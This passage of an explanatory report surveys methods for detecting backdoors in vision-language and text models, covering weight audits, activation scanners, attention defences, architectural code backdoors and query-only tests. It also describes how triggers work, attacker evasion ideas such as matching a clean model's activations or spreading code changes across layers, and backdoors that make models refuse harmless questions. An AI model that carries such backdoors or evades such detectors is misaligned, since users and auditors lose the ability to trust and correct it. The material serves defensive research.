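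The researchers in both studies knew the real trigger, so they could check whether the repair had worked. Someone repairing a downloaded model can check only that the recovered trigger no longer works. InverTune's first stage also cannot show by itself whether a model has a backdoor, because some label will always show the largest increase, even in a clean model. Sun and colleagues designed it for a model that the user already suspects.

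### Reading the weights without running the model

Some newer methods do read the weights directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in a language model's vocabulary by how likely it is to be part of a trigger. It needs no data, no collection of backdoored models and no reason to suspect a backdoor. The highest-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The researchers finalized the method before building those triggers, so they could not have adjusted it to fit them.

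Both models in that study, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are small and text-only. The method ranks tokens, and a visual trigger isn't a token in any vocabulary. In eight models trained with a penalty as a countermeasure, another token ranked first overall, although the real trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined.

For VLMs, the main evidence is the defensive part of *TrojanMaxxing*, the November 2026 study from Purdue and Stony Brook universities. Bagchi and three co-authors gave an AI agent read-only access to a model's weights and asked whether anyone had edited them. The agent could not run the model and had no clean copy, sample inputs or images containing the trigger. The agent could answer "edited", "unedited" or "undetermined". It flagged every edited VLM and no clean one.

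According to its notes, the agent relied on several signs in the edited models' weights. A few layers had unusually large weights while neighbouring layers looked normal. Some weights carried signals through parts of the network that were otherwise nearly inactive. Others pointed directly at particular output words, such as "Safe" in models that screen pictures for harmful content. When the agent found large weights in a clean model, it checked whether they formed a dedicated path to one output word or were a normal part of the model's design.

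The result is striking, but the sample is very small. The study does not give the number of audits, but it included only seven edited models, made from five original VLMs. If the agent audited all 12 models once each, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 59% and a false alarm rate as high as 52%.

All the edits also came from one method, in which an AI agent directly changes a small number of weights. The study did not test the auditor, itself an AI agent, on backdoors created by training on poisoned data. These may spread over far more weights and leave no sharp contrast between layers.

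The auditor was also asked a narrower question than whether the model had a backdoor. People also edit weights directly for harmless reasons, such as correcting a fact or improving a model's mathematics, and an auditor that detects editing might flag those models too. The pointers to particular output words are better evidence of a backdoor, but using clean models in the study did not test whether the auditor can tell a harmful edit from a harmless one.

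### What a flagged model means

The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on the scanner's accuracy and on how common backdoors are among the models scanned. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Scanning 100,000 models would give the following results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
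| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models, or about 2%, have a backdoor. A flagged model is still about 19 times as likely to have one as a model picked at random, so the scan is informative. But anyone who publicly accused the developer of every flagged model would be wrong about 98% of the time.

A pass is more reassuring, because only about one in 19,000 models that pass has a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. That figure holds only if the scanner catches 95% of the backdoors in circulation. Researchers measured the published detection rates on particular kinds of trigger that they had implanted themselves, and a scanner for image encoders could miss every backdoor in a language model.

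Nobody knows what share of public models have backdoors, so one in 1,000 is only an illustration. If one in ten models from a certain source had a backdoor, the same scanner's warnings would be right 68% of the time. A scan is therefore much more useful when there is already a reason for suspicion, such as an unknown uploader or a checksum that doesn't match.

If one in 1,000 models has a backdoor, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half the warnings to be correct. To show that it is that reliable, a scanner would have to check about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm. CLIP-Inspector's test included ten clean models. AMDET's included 1,800, and its published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 150 of them.

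Scanning the flagged models again with a second method would help if the two methods made unrelated mistakes. If the second method also had the same error rates as the first, about 27% of the models flagged by both would have backdoors. In practice, the mistakes are likely to overlap, because a natural backdoor that causes a false positive in one trigger search may well cause one in another.

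## What do a model's internal activations and code reveal?

An inspector can also look for a backdoor in how the model processes an input. The model's weights stay the same for every input, but each layer uses them to calculate new numbers, called activations. A trigger must change some of these activations to change the answer, but an inspector usually has no input that contains the trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner for text models

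In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that tries to make a model write out its backdoor's trigger. The scanner relies on three signatures of a backdoor, all of which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found in text-only language models (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026).

Poisoned models tend to leak the data used to poison them. A chat model learns from examples with markers that show where each turn begins. When given only the marker that opens the user's turn, poisoned models often continued with a complete poisoning example, including the trigger. Across 12 poisoned copies of the model Phi-4-mini, the leaked text matched poisoning examples more closely than clean ones.

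Triggers also change the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens drew mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt drew very little on the trigger, so a chart of attention between tokens shows two separate triangles.

Inexact triggers could also activate the backdoors. The researchers tested random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with eight billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. A scanner can therefore expose some backdoors without recovering the whole trigger.

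The scanner works in four steps:

1. Collect leaked text. The scanner gives the model the opening marker and generates 510 outputs, varying how the model picks each next token.
2. Find repeated fragments. It groups outputs that share short sequences of characters, keeps the sequences found in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. Score the candidates. It places pieces of them in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts.
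4. Test the ten best. It checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three measurements:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma\,A(x,p)+\delta\,H(x,p)+\zeta\,D(x,p)\big]$$

Here x is the candidate, p is a question from the set P, and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A is the average attention from the question's tokens to the candidate's. H is mainly the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token, plus penalties for answers that stop immediately or repeat one token. D is based on how probable the model's original answer remains when the candidate is placed before the question. A real trigger should lower all three, so the scanner looks for the lowest total.

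If a model assigns equal probability to four possible next words, the entropy is 2 bits. If a candidate makes one of those words 99% likely and the other three share the remaining 1%, the entropy falls to about 0.1 bits.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner caught 36 of these. In the five it missed, the trigger either wasn't among the repeated fragments or didn't score well enough to reach the final test. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a sample that small is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 25%. The other six poisoned models wrote insecure code when the trigger was present, and the scanner caught five.

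The search requires no knowledge of the target behaviour, but the final test depends on the kind of behaviour the inspector is looking for. For fixed responses, it measures how similar the answers to 24 different questions become. For insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs. Both tests could miss a backdoor that changes one detail in an otherwise normal answer.

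Microsoft says the scanner also needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers add to identify their own models. The company had not tried it on multimodal models. Visual triggers would be especially hard to find, because a VLM that writes only text could leak a poisoned caption but not the image patch that went with it. A backdoor implanted by editing the weights may also leave no poisoning data to leak.

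Even ordinary poisoning doesn't always leave much for a scanner to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (September 2026) tried the leakage method on a seven-billion-parameter text model they had backdoored themselves. Only 1 of 512 samples touched on the backdoor. Their backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt, such as an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, rather than to a fixed phrase. Poisoning examples for such a backdoor need not share any wording, so the scanner might find no repeated fragment even if more of them leaked.

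### Comparing a suspect with a trained reference

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on leaks, called activation-matched fine-tuning. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a new set of prompts and measure where their activations differ:

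$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\mathrm{ref}}(x),\,h_l^{\mathrm{sus}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol h<sub>l</sub> stands for the activations at layer l for the last token of prompt x, in both the reference model and the suspect model. If the two models' activations agree at every layer, s is close to zero.

Prompts that resemble the trigger can also get high scores, so an inspector may get a clue without guessing the trigger exactly. To test this, the researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts and compared the ranking with how relevant each group was to the backdoor. Their measure rewards rankings that put relevant groups near the top, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The ranking for the Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a published model with a fixed-string trigger, the ranking scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

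An AI model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers manually specified a few groups of prompts related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would include similar ones. This is plausible for Harry Potter but less plausible for an arbitrary string of characters. If the method were adapted to VLMs, an ordinary photo collection might contain nothing similar to an attacker's patch.

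An attacker might also train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. Haselhorst and colleagues found that this could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor, but it is only one way to evade detection. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) introduces a benchmark for text models that includes a backdoor designed to escape notice. Some techniques tested there could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

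### Attention in generative VLMs

A company that runs a VLM can check each input as it arrives instead of searching for the trigger beforehand. CleanSight, the method in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, does this by measuring how the model divides its attention between the picture and the question.

In the middle layers of a VLM, picture tokens normally receive much less attention than the words of the question. Researchers found that a visual trigger reverses this in backdoored models, and called the effect attention stealing. The picture tokens covering the trigger gained the most attention.

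CleanSight makes its measurements in three consecutive middle layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which calculate attention separately. For each head, CleanSight divides the attention that goes to the picture by the attention that goes to the question. It then compares these ratios with those from 200 clean examples:

$$d=\sqrt{\sum_k\left(\frac{s_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2}$$

Here s<sub>k</sub> is one head's ratio for the new input, and μ<sub>k</sub> and σ<sub>k</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of that head's ratio on the clean examples. If a head has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a ratio of 0.9 is six standard deviations away, so this head adds 36 to the sum. CleanSight flags the input if its d is higher than the d of 99% of the clean examples.

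When CleanSight flags an input, it finds every picture token that receives unusually high attention from any head and makes later layers ignore those tokens. The model then answers from the rest of the picture instead of rejecting the input. CleanSight requires no retraining, but whoever uses it must be able to read and change the model's attention while it runs. With a closed model, only the provider can do that.

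The main tests used six attacks on LLaVA-1.5, across two sets of questions about images and two sets of captions. Without a defence, almost every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. With CleanSight, none succeeded more than 4.8% of the time. Blurring the image barely affected most attacks. Removing 90% of the image tokens at random also left the attack success rate near 100%, so it matters which tokens are removed. In smaller tests on a larger LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and a Qwen model, CleanSight cut the success rate to zero.

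The researchers describe performance on clean inputs as almost unchanged by CleanSight. On VQAv2, the model with a BadNets backdoor scored 62.6 with CleanSight and 62.9 without it. But on OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, CleanSight lowered the score of the model with a VLOOD backdoor from 66.5 to 53.3. The Qwen model lost between two and six points, depending on the attack.

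These models were also heavily poisoned. Half of the 3,000 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with about 1% in the main tests of *BackdoorVLM*. TrojVLM, which is designed to keep the answer relevant to the picture, was the hardest attack for CleanSight to suppress. The researchers suspect that it shifts attention less because it preserves more of the normal answer.

CleanSight checks for attention shifting from the question to the picture, so it may miss a trigger in the question itself. That would be a serious gap, since many of the combined triggers in *BackdoorVLM* worked with the text alone.

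### Hiding parts of a picture

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the image encoder instead of the whole VLM. It covers more and more of a picture and measures how the encoder's vector for it changes. The vector should change gradually for an ordinary picture. For a triggered picture, it should hardly change while the trigger still works, then jump once enough of the trigger is covered.

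BackdoorIDS divides an image into 256 squares and hides them one at a time in random order, stopping after three quarters. The encoder produces a vector at each stage. BackdoorIDS measures the average distance between the first five vectors and multiplies it by a constant, which is 50 for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. It uses the result as the radius for DBSCAN, a method that groups points that are close together, and flags the image if the vectors form more than one group.

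Suppose the first five vectors of a triggered picture are 0.002 apart on average, which gives a radius of 0.1. If the vector later jumps by 0.3, the points before and after the jump will probably form separate groups. The first vectors of an ordinary picture might be 0.01 apart, which gives a radius of 0.5, so the same jump would not split the group.

This method requires no clean examples, training or knowledge of the trigger. It uses only the encoder's output vectors, so in principle someone could run it through an interface that returns embeddings, though each picture would take nearly 200 requests.

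| Attack | Image encoder | Triggered pictures caught | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP with ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP with ViT-B/32 | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5's encoder | 97.0% | 23.8% |

BackdoorIDS has a high detection rate but also a high false alarm rate. If 10 of 10,000 pictures sent to LLaVA-1.5 had a trigger, BackdoorIDS would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag almost 2,400 clean ones. When Huang, Li and colleagues counted every rejected clean picture as a failure, CLIP's accuracy with ViT-B/32 fell from 61.4% to 46.9%. They report that using more than five vectors to set the radius can bring the false alarm rate close to zero, though it lowers the detection rate somewhat.

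With Drupe, the trigger worked on only 49% of the pictures that BackdoorIDS missed, compared with about 90% of those it caught, so some of the missed pictures were harmless. JPEG compression was a more serious problem. On CLIP with ViT-B/32, detection failed completely once the compression quality fell below 40 out of 100. Heavily compressed pictures are common online, so a service would need to test the detector on the kinds of files its users send.

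Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also use CLIP's text encoder in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*. They found that a triggered picture's vector is close to that of the attacker's caption but much further from those of its paraphrases. A normal photograph of a dog has a vector close to those of both "a photo of a dog" and its paraphrases.

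Subspace Detection, a method from Song and colleagues, finds the caption that CLIP matches to a picture and collects paraphrases of it. The vectors of these paraphrases define a subspace, a small set of directions within CLIP's much larger vector space. The method then searches this subspace for the region that best separates normal pictures from triggered ones, and flags any picture that lies far from that region. Song and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed earlier detectors against leading attacks on CLIP and worked across several datasets. Because it compares a picture with a caption, it would need changes to work on a VLM that writes free text.

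### Does finding the mechanism give control over it?

CleanSight can suppress a backdoor because the parts of the picture that reveal the trigger also cause the target behaviour. Some internal signals, however, reveal a trigger without causing the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied this difference in Gaperon, a family of English-French text models. Gaperon's developers had built in harmless backdoors that make the models switch from English to French or German.

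The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's activations into simpler parts. An autoencoder learns a large collection of directions, called features, and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them:

$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activations, b is a constant, d<sub>j</sub> is the direction of feature j, and h<sub>j</sub> is how strongly that feature is active. To find features linked to the trigger, the researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary text and with translation requests. The translation requests helped them rule out features that respond to any switch into French or German.

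They then tested in two ways whether a feature controls the behaviour. In ablation, they set h<sub>j</sub> to zero on triggered prompts and checked whether the model stopped switching language. In steering, they added the feature's direction to the activations for ordinary prompts and checked whether the model started switching. The table shows results from layer 15 of the eight-billion-parameter model. F1 combines how many triggered prompts a feature detects with how rarely it responds to anything else, and a perfect score is 1.

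| Trigger | Type of autoencoder | Text used to train it | Best F1 | Switched language when steered | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | JumpReLU | Ordinary | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
| French | JumpReLU | Extra triggered examples | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| French | Matryoshka | Extra triggered examples | 1.00 | 2% | 6 points |
| German | JumpReLU | Ordinary | 0.95 | 7% | 2 points |

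Two types of autoencoder found features that detected the French trigger perfectly, but only one type gave much control over it. The German trigger was easy to detect but very hard to control, possibly because German made up less than 1% of the models' training text. Each column gives the best result from a group of runs, so the figures in a row may come from different autoencoders.

The most useful features were in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Some features from the attention and feed-forward layers detected the trigger reliably, but changing them rarely affected the language.

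Removing a backdoor this way can also damage normal abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), an earlier study of the same models, found that the triggers partly use the same attention heads that normally determine the output language. Of the heads important for either processing the trigger or determining the output language, 18% to 43% were important for both, depending on the model.

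Antoun and colleagues knew the triggers, which an inspector generally doesn't. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors without knowing the trigger, by adding a direction to the activations of 16 backdoored text models with up to eight billion parameters. They first derived the direction from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect this kind of model. It worked no better than a random direction, and no single adjustment disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction derived from the trigger worked better, but calculating it requires already knowing the trigger.

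They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A developer who uses steering to repair a model should therefore test its written answers as well as its multiple-choice ones.

Other attempts to work backwards from activations have had mixed results. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the inspector knows the target behaviour but not its trigger. They recovered meaning-based triggers from simple test models, but their methods failed in more realistic settings. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in fine-tuned language models with the same neurons in the original models, and found that the differences help an auditor discover hidden behaviours. This comparison requires a trusted original, as AMDET does for CLIP's text encoder.

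### Code that changes how a model runs

An architectural backdoor is in the code that runs a model, so inspecting the weights can miss it. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of backdoor on several VLMs without poisoning any data. When a text trigger was present, Qwen3-VL refused every harmless question in two test sets, and LLaVA-1.5 refused at least 98.7%. Accuracy on clean inputs did not change.

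The researchers then asked 14 machine-learning practitioners to review the code. Ten were PhD students, one was a master's student and three worked in industry. Each reviewer received a clean and an altered file for each of two VLMs, Qwen3-VL and the older BLIP. The alteration made up about 1% to 1.5% of each altered file.

In the first part, the participants had 15 minutes to choose the file they preferred from each pair, and did not know that any file might contain a backdoor. None raised a security concern. Eight preferred the altered file for Qwen3-VL and ten for BLIP, for reasons such as coding style and apparent extra features.

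The researchers then warned the participants that a backdoor might be present, described in general terms how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One participant found the altered code in the Qwen3-VL file, and nobody found it in the BLIP file. Several participants marked harmless code as suspicious.

Fourteen people are too few to estimate how often reviewers in general would miss such code, and a professional audit would last longer than 20 minutes. But the test was also easier than real life in one way, because participants already had the right files and did not have to search a whole repository. Someone who has the official version of a file can automatically compare it with the copy under review and see every changed line, but they still have to work out what the change does. A new type of model may have no official version to compare.

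Briglia and colleagues also propose a detector that watches the model run instead of examining the code. Activations normally change in a fairly regular way from one layer to the next, and the altered code disturbs this when the trigger appears. The detector measures the similarity between each layer's activations and the next layer's:

$$\psi_l(x)=\cos(\phi_{l-1},\phi_l)\quad\text{for each layer } l \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } L$$

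Here φ<sub>l</sub> is the set of activations after layer l, and L is the number of layers. BLIP's text encoder gives 12 such numbers. For Qwen3-VL, the researchers calculated three kinds of similarity at each of 36 steps, which gives 108. They passed the numbers to an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits data at random and treats a point as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. They trained the forest only on clean examples.

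| | BLIP, searching for pictures | Qwen3-VL, answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs caught | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 500 of 500 (100%) |
| Clean inputs wrongly flagged | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Trigger ranked as the main cause | 94.0% | 99.8% |

For the last row, the researchers also measured how much each part of the input contributed to the alarm. This can show an inspector what the trigger is, which the alarm alone doesn't. For Qwen3-VL, removing the word that contributed most cancelled the alarm in 491 of 500 cases.

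The detector needs access to the model's activations and clean examples of its task. It can't raise an alarm until someone uses the trigger, and an alarm doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. The researchers tested it only on their own type of alteration, which affects a single layer. They acknowledge that an attacker could spread the change over several layers to make it harder to notice.

Software can check a model's code for some kinds of tampering without waiting for a trigger. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, from Google DeepMind, describes how altered code could let one user read or change another's answers when a server processes their requests together in a batch. The researchers built a tool that traces how information moves through the model's calculations and can prove that requests in the same batch do not affect one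 another. They used it on models from Hugging Face and found more than 200 in which information leaked between requests. These leaks were unintended side effects of a technique for making models run faster.

The proof covers only the separation between users. It doesn't rule out triggers in the code that change a user's own answer, and it can't detect a backdoor that the model learned in training, because a model with such a backdoor runs the same code as a clean one.

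## What can be tested through an interface alone?

Customers of a closed model can't scan its weights or record its activations, but they can send it inputs and study the outputs. They may want to know whether a particular input contains a trigger, or whether the model has a backdoor at all. Most detection methods that researchers call black-box test only single inputs, on the assumption that the model has a backdoor.

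*Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested two detectors on image classifiers with and without a backdoor. One, TeCo, distorts a picture, for instance by adding noise or fog, and checks how robust the predicted label is. The other, from *SCALE-UP* (2023), amplifies the pixel values and checks whether the label stays the same. On a classifier with a BadNets backdoor, their AUCs were 81% and 79%. On a clean classifier, they were 45% and 51%, about the same as guessing.

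A trigger has no effect on a clean model, so input detectors have no attack to find there, but they can still flag ordinary pictures. An alarm is therefore not evidence that the model has a backdoor. Huang, Chen and colleagues recommend testing the model first, and screening its inputs only if it has a backdoor and people must use it anyway.

### Comparing a picture with misleading descriptions

Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, designed a detector for single pictures sent to CLIP. A normal photograph of a goldfish matches a description of a goldfish's fins and colour better than it matches the word "goldfish" followed by a sentence about a city street. A trigger is usually a meaningless pattern that dominates the picture's vector, so a triggered picture should respond less to such changes in the text. The method has five steps:

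1. For each category, a language model writes several sentences that describe it and one short sentence that has nothing to do with it.
2. The tester attaches the unrelated sentence to the category's name, which makes a misleading description.
3. CLIP produces vectors for the picture and all the descriptions.
4. For each category, the tester subtracts the picture's similarity to the misleading description from its similarity to the helpful ones, then adds up the differences.
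5. The tester flags the picture if the total is unusually low.

$$\Omega(x)=\sum_{j}\left[\cos\Big(V(x),\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}T(h_{jk})\Big)-\cos\big(V(x),\,T(r_j)\big)\right]$$

V and T are the image and text encoders, h<sub>jk</sub> is the k-th of m helpful descriptions of category j, and r<sub>j</sub> is its misleading description. The sum covers every category because the tester doesn't know which one the picture belongs to. Suppose there are 1,000 categories, and the difference averages 0.03 for a clean picture and 0.01 for a triggered one. The totals are then 30 and 10, and a cut-off of 20 would separate the two pictures.

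Niu and colleagues suggest setting the cut-off at the lowest total in a small set of clean pictures. With 200 clean pictures, a new one has about a one in 201 chance of falling below the cut-off, so false alarms should be rare. The cut-off might still be so low that it misses many triggered pictures.

In the main tests, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The table shows each detector's average AUC over four attacks, for three target categories, and the time it took to check 50,000 images.

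| Detector | Ant | Banana | Basketball | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 42.1% | 45.9% | 43.7% | 4 hours 14 minutes |
| SCALE-UP | 71.6% | 74.3% | 71.5% | 9 minutes |
| TeCo | 94.5% | 89.0% | 88.1% | 10 hours 38 minutes |
| BDetCLIP | 96.4% | 94.6% | 97.5% | 3 minutes |

BDetCLIP is fast because it converts the descriptions into vectors only once. Each picture then takes one request, compared with nearly 200 for BackdoorIDS.

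BDetCLIP's performance depends heavily on the wording of the misleading descriptions. Raising the word limit for these unrelated sentences from 10 to 30 lowered its AUC for one attack from 88.7% to 64.4%. BDetCLIP also did poorly against BadCLIP, the attack that resisted CleanCLIP's repair. Its AUC was 69.4%, compared with 79.4% for STRIP, which had done worse than chance in the main tests. After a CleanCLIP repair, BDetCLIP's AUC rose to 90.9%, even though the trigger still worked 90.2% of the time.

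BDetCLIP needs the vectors for both pictures and text, from the same model. A VLM that writes answers normally returns neither.

### Scrambling the question

Trap on Text is a detector for generative VLMs that changes the question but not the picture. Rong, Huang and colleagues built it on the same attention shift that CleanSight uses (*Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, 2026). If a trigger in the picture draws attention away from the question, changing the question should hardly affect the answer.

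1. The detector asks the original question and records the answer.
2. It replaces every token of the question with a random one and asks again about the same picture.
3. If the two answers share no phrase of a certain minimum length, it treats the input as clean.
4. If they do share one, it compares how confident the model was each time, and flags the input if its confidence barely changed.

The detector measures confidence with the average entropy of the answer's tokens:

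$$H(a)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i}p_t^{(i)}\log p_t^{(i)}$$

Here T is the number of tokens in answer a, and p<sub>t</sub><sup>(i)</sup> is the probability the model gives to vocabulary item i at position t. The detector flags the input if the entropies of the two answers differ by less than a set amount.

Suppose someone asks how many cats are in a picture. A clean model might answer "two cats" with an entropy of 0.1, then give an unrelated answer to the scrambled question. Even if it mentioned two cats again, the answer would probably be less certain, with an entropy of perhaps 1.5. If the picture contained the trigger, a model with a refusal backdoor would refuse both times, with an entropy near 0.1 in each case.

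Rong and colleagues tested Trap on Text on LLaVA-1.5 and the eight-billion-parameter InternVL2.5, using two sets of questions about images. They poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning data with either a patch or a change to the whole image. Without a defence, the triggers had a success rate between 91.2% and 100%. Trap on Text cut this to at most 0.3%, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by no more than 0.01 percentage points. Three other defences, which try to clean the image, left the success rate at 69% or higher. When only 1% of the data was poisoned, the success rate with Trap on Text was up to 4.8%.

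All these tests used a refusal as the target behaviour, which is the easiest kind for this method to catch because a refusal doesn't depend on the question. When the researchers made the task harder by training the model to vary the wording of its refusals, the success rate was still below 5%. They did not test a backdoor that changes one detail of an otherwise normal answer. If a model calls a car a banana only when someone asks about traffic, scrambling the question might remove the banana from the second answer, and the input would pass as clean.

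Trap on Text has a similar problem when the trigger is in the text. Replacing every token of the question also removes the trigger, so the answer changes as it would for a clean input. Rong and colleagues reported success against a trigger that combined a patch with a word, but that backdoor worked only 22% to 32% of the time without any defence.

The method needs the probability of every possible token at each step, but not the weights. Rong and colleagues assume the defender is the company running the model, which can easily obtain these probabilities.

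### Testing a whole model by query

Some researchers have used queries to test whole models, mostly image classifiers and text-only language models, for backdoors. *AEVA* (2021) presents a test for classifiers that uses only the predicted labels and 40 clean pictures per label. The test looks for a backdoor and the label that the backdoor targets.

BProm, the method in *Prompting the Unseen*, adapts a suspect classifier to a new task without changing its weights. It surrounds each new picture with a border of noise and adjusts the noise so that the classifier sorts the pictures as accurately as possible. This works less well on a backdoored classifier, because a trigger that can push any picture into the target category distorts the boundaries between categories. To judge whether a result is poor enough to suggest a backdoor, BProm trains about 20 small classifiers, some with backdoors, and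 learns to tell the backdoored ones from the clean ones by their outputs.

BProm detected two backdoor attacks on classifiers of small photographs with an AUC of 100%. But it needs the suspect model's probability for every label and some pictures like those the model was trained on. A generative VLM has no fixed set of labels, and few outsiders could train the 20 comparable models that BProm would require.

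*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes BAIT, a method for text models that searches for the target text instead of the trigger. Training a model on a fixed target makes each word of the target likely to follow the one before it. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and looks for continuations that stay highly probable after many different prompts. Its AUC averaged 98% across 153 models, but it needs the output probabilities.

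Another method, ICLScan, puts a few examples of a new trigger in the prompt, among a larger number of normal examples. Backdoored models pick up the new trigger more readily than clean ones. ICLScan detected backdoors almost perfectly with 10 to 20 queries, but the tester has to know what kind of target behaviour to look for.

Hasan and Hossain's own method, self-feeding, needs only text. The tester asks an ordinary question, sends the model's answer back as the next input, and repeats this up to ten times. The conversation drifts towards the fine-tuning material, which may include the trigger. Microsoft's scanner exploits a similar leak. Hasan and Hossain put backdoors in six text models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and started 20 conversations with each. They found the backdoor in five of the six models. When they repeated the same question instead, they succeeded only once in 120 attempts.

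Only 19.2% of the conversations exposed a backdoor. If every conversation had that chance independently, at least one of 20 would expose a backdoor about 99% of the time. But one model never revealed its backdoor, so the chance varies between models and more conversations may not help. These backdoors also produced openly malicious text, which is easy to recognise. With a VLM, self-feeding could reproduce a trigger phrase but not an image patch, because the output is text.

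Queries alone have been less useful for generative VLMs. *EntropyScan*, which tests whole VLMs, needs the weights and the developer's official clean version for comparison. *Under the Skin* (2026) cites another method, Lie Detector, which uses cross-examination to look for backdoors in generative VLMs.

### What commercial interfaces return

Whether a customer can use these methods depends on what the provider's interface returns.

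| Method | What it judges | Models tested | Outputs it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDetCLIP | One picture | CLIP | Image and text vectors |
| Trap on Text | One picture with a question | Generative VLMs | Answers and token probabilities |
| AEVA | A whole model | Image classifiers | Labels |
| BProm | A whole model | Image classifiers | Probability of every label |
| BAIT | A whole model | Text models | Token probabilities |
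| Self-feeding | A whole model | Text models | Text |

Access to token probabilities has become less common. In July 2025, *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) listed OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek as providers. That month, Dong (2025) announced them for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them. The reply was that the omission was intended for all 3.X models, but the reply did not cover the newer Gemini 4.

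It is less clear which OpenAI models return token probabilities. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report getting some from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4, at least with reasoning switched off, and quote an error message stating that reasoning models don't support them. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, customers can switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If probabilities are still unavailable with reasoning on, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't return them.

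Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude with OpenAI's software, says that requests for probabilities are "ignored" and that the corresponding response field is always empty. Customers could instead estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly. With 1,000 requests, they could measure a word's 1% chance of appearing to within about 0.6 percentage points. But recent Claude models accept only 0.99 for the top_p setting, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together account for 99% of the probability. If a backdoor only slightly raised the probability of its target output, that output could fall in the excluded 1% and never appear.

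Even when an interface returns probabilities, it usually gives them only for the most likely tokens. One user requested probabilities for the top 20 tokens from GPT-5.4. A tester could use these probabilities to estimate the entropy for Trap on Text, but not to calculate it exactly.

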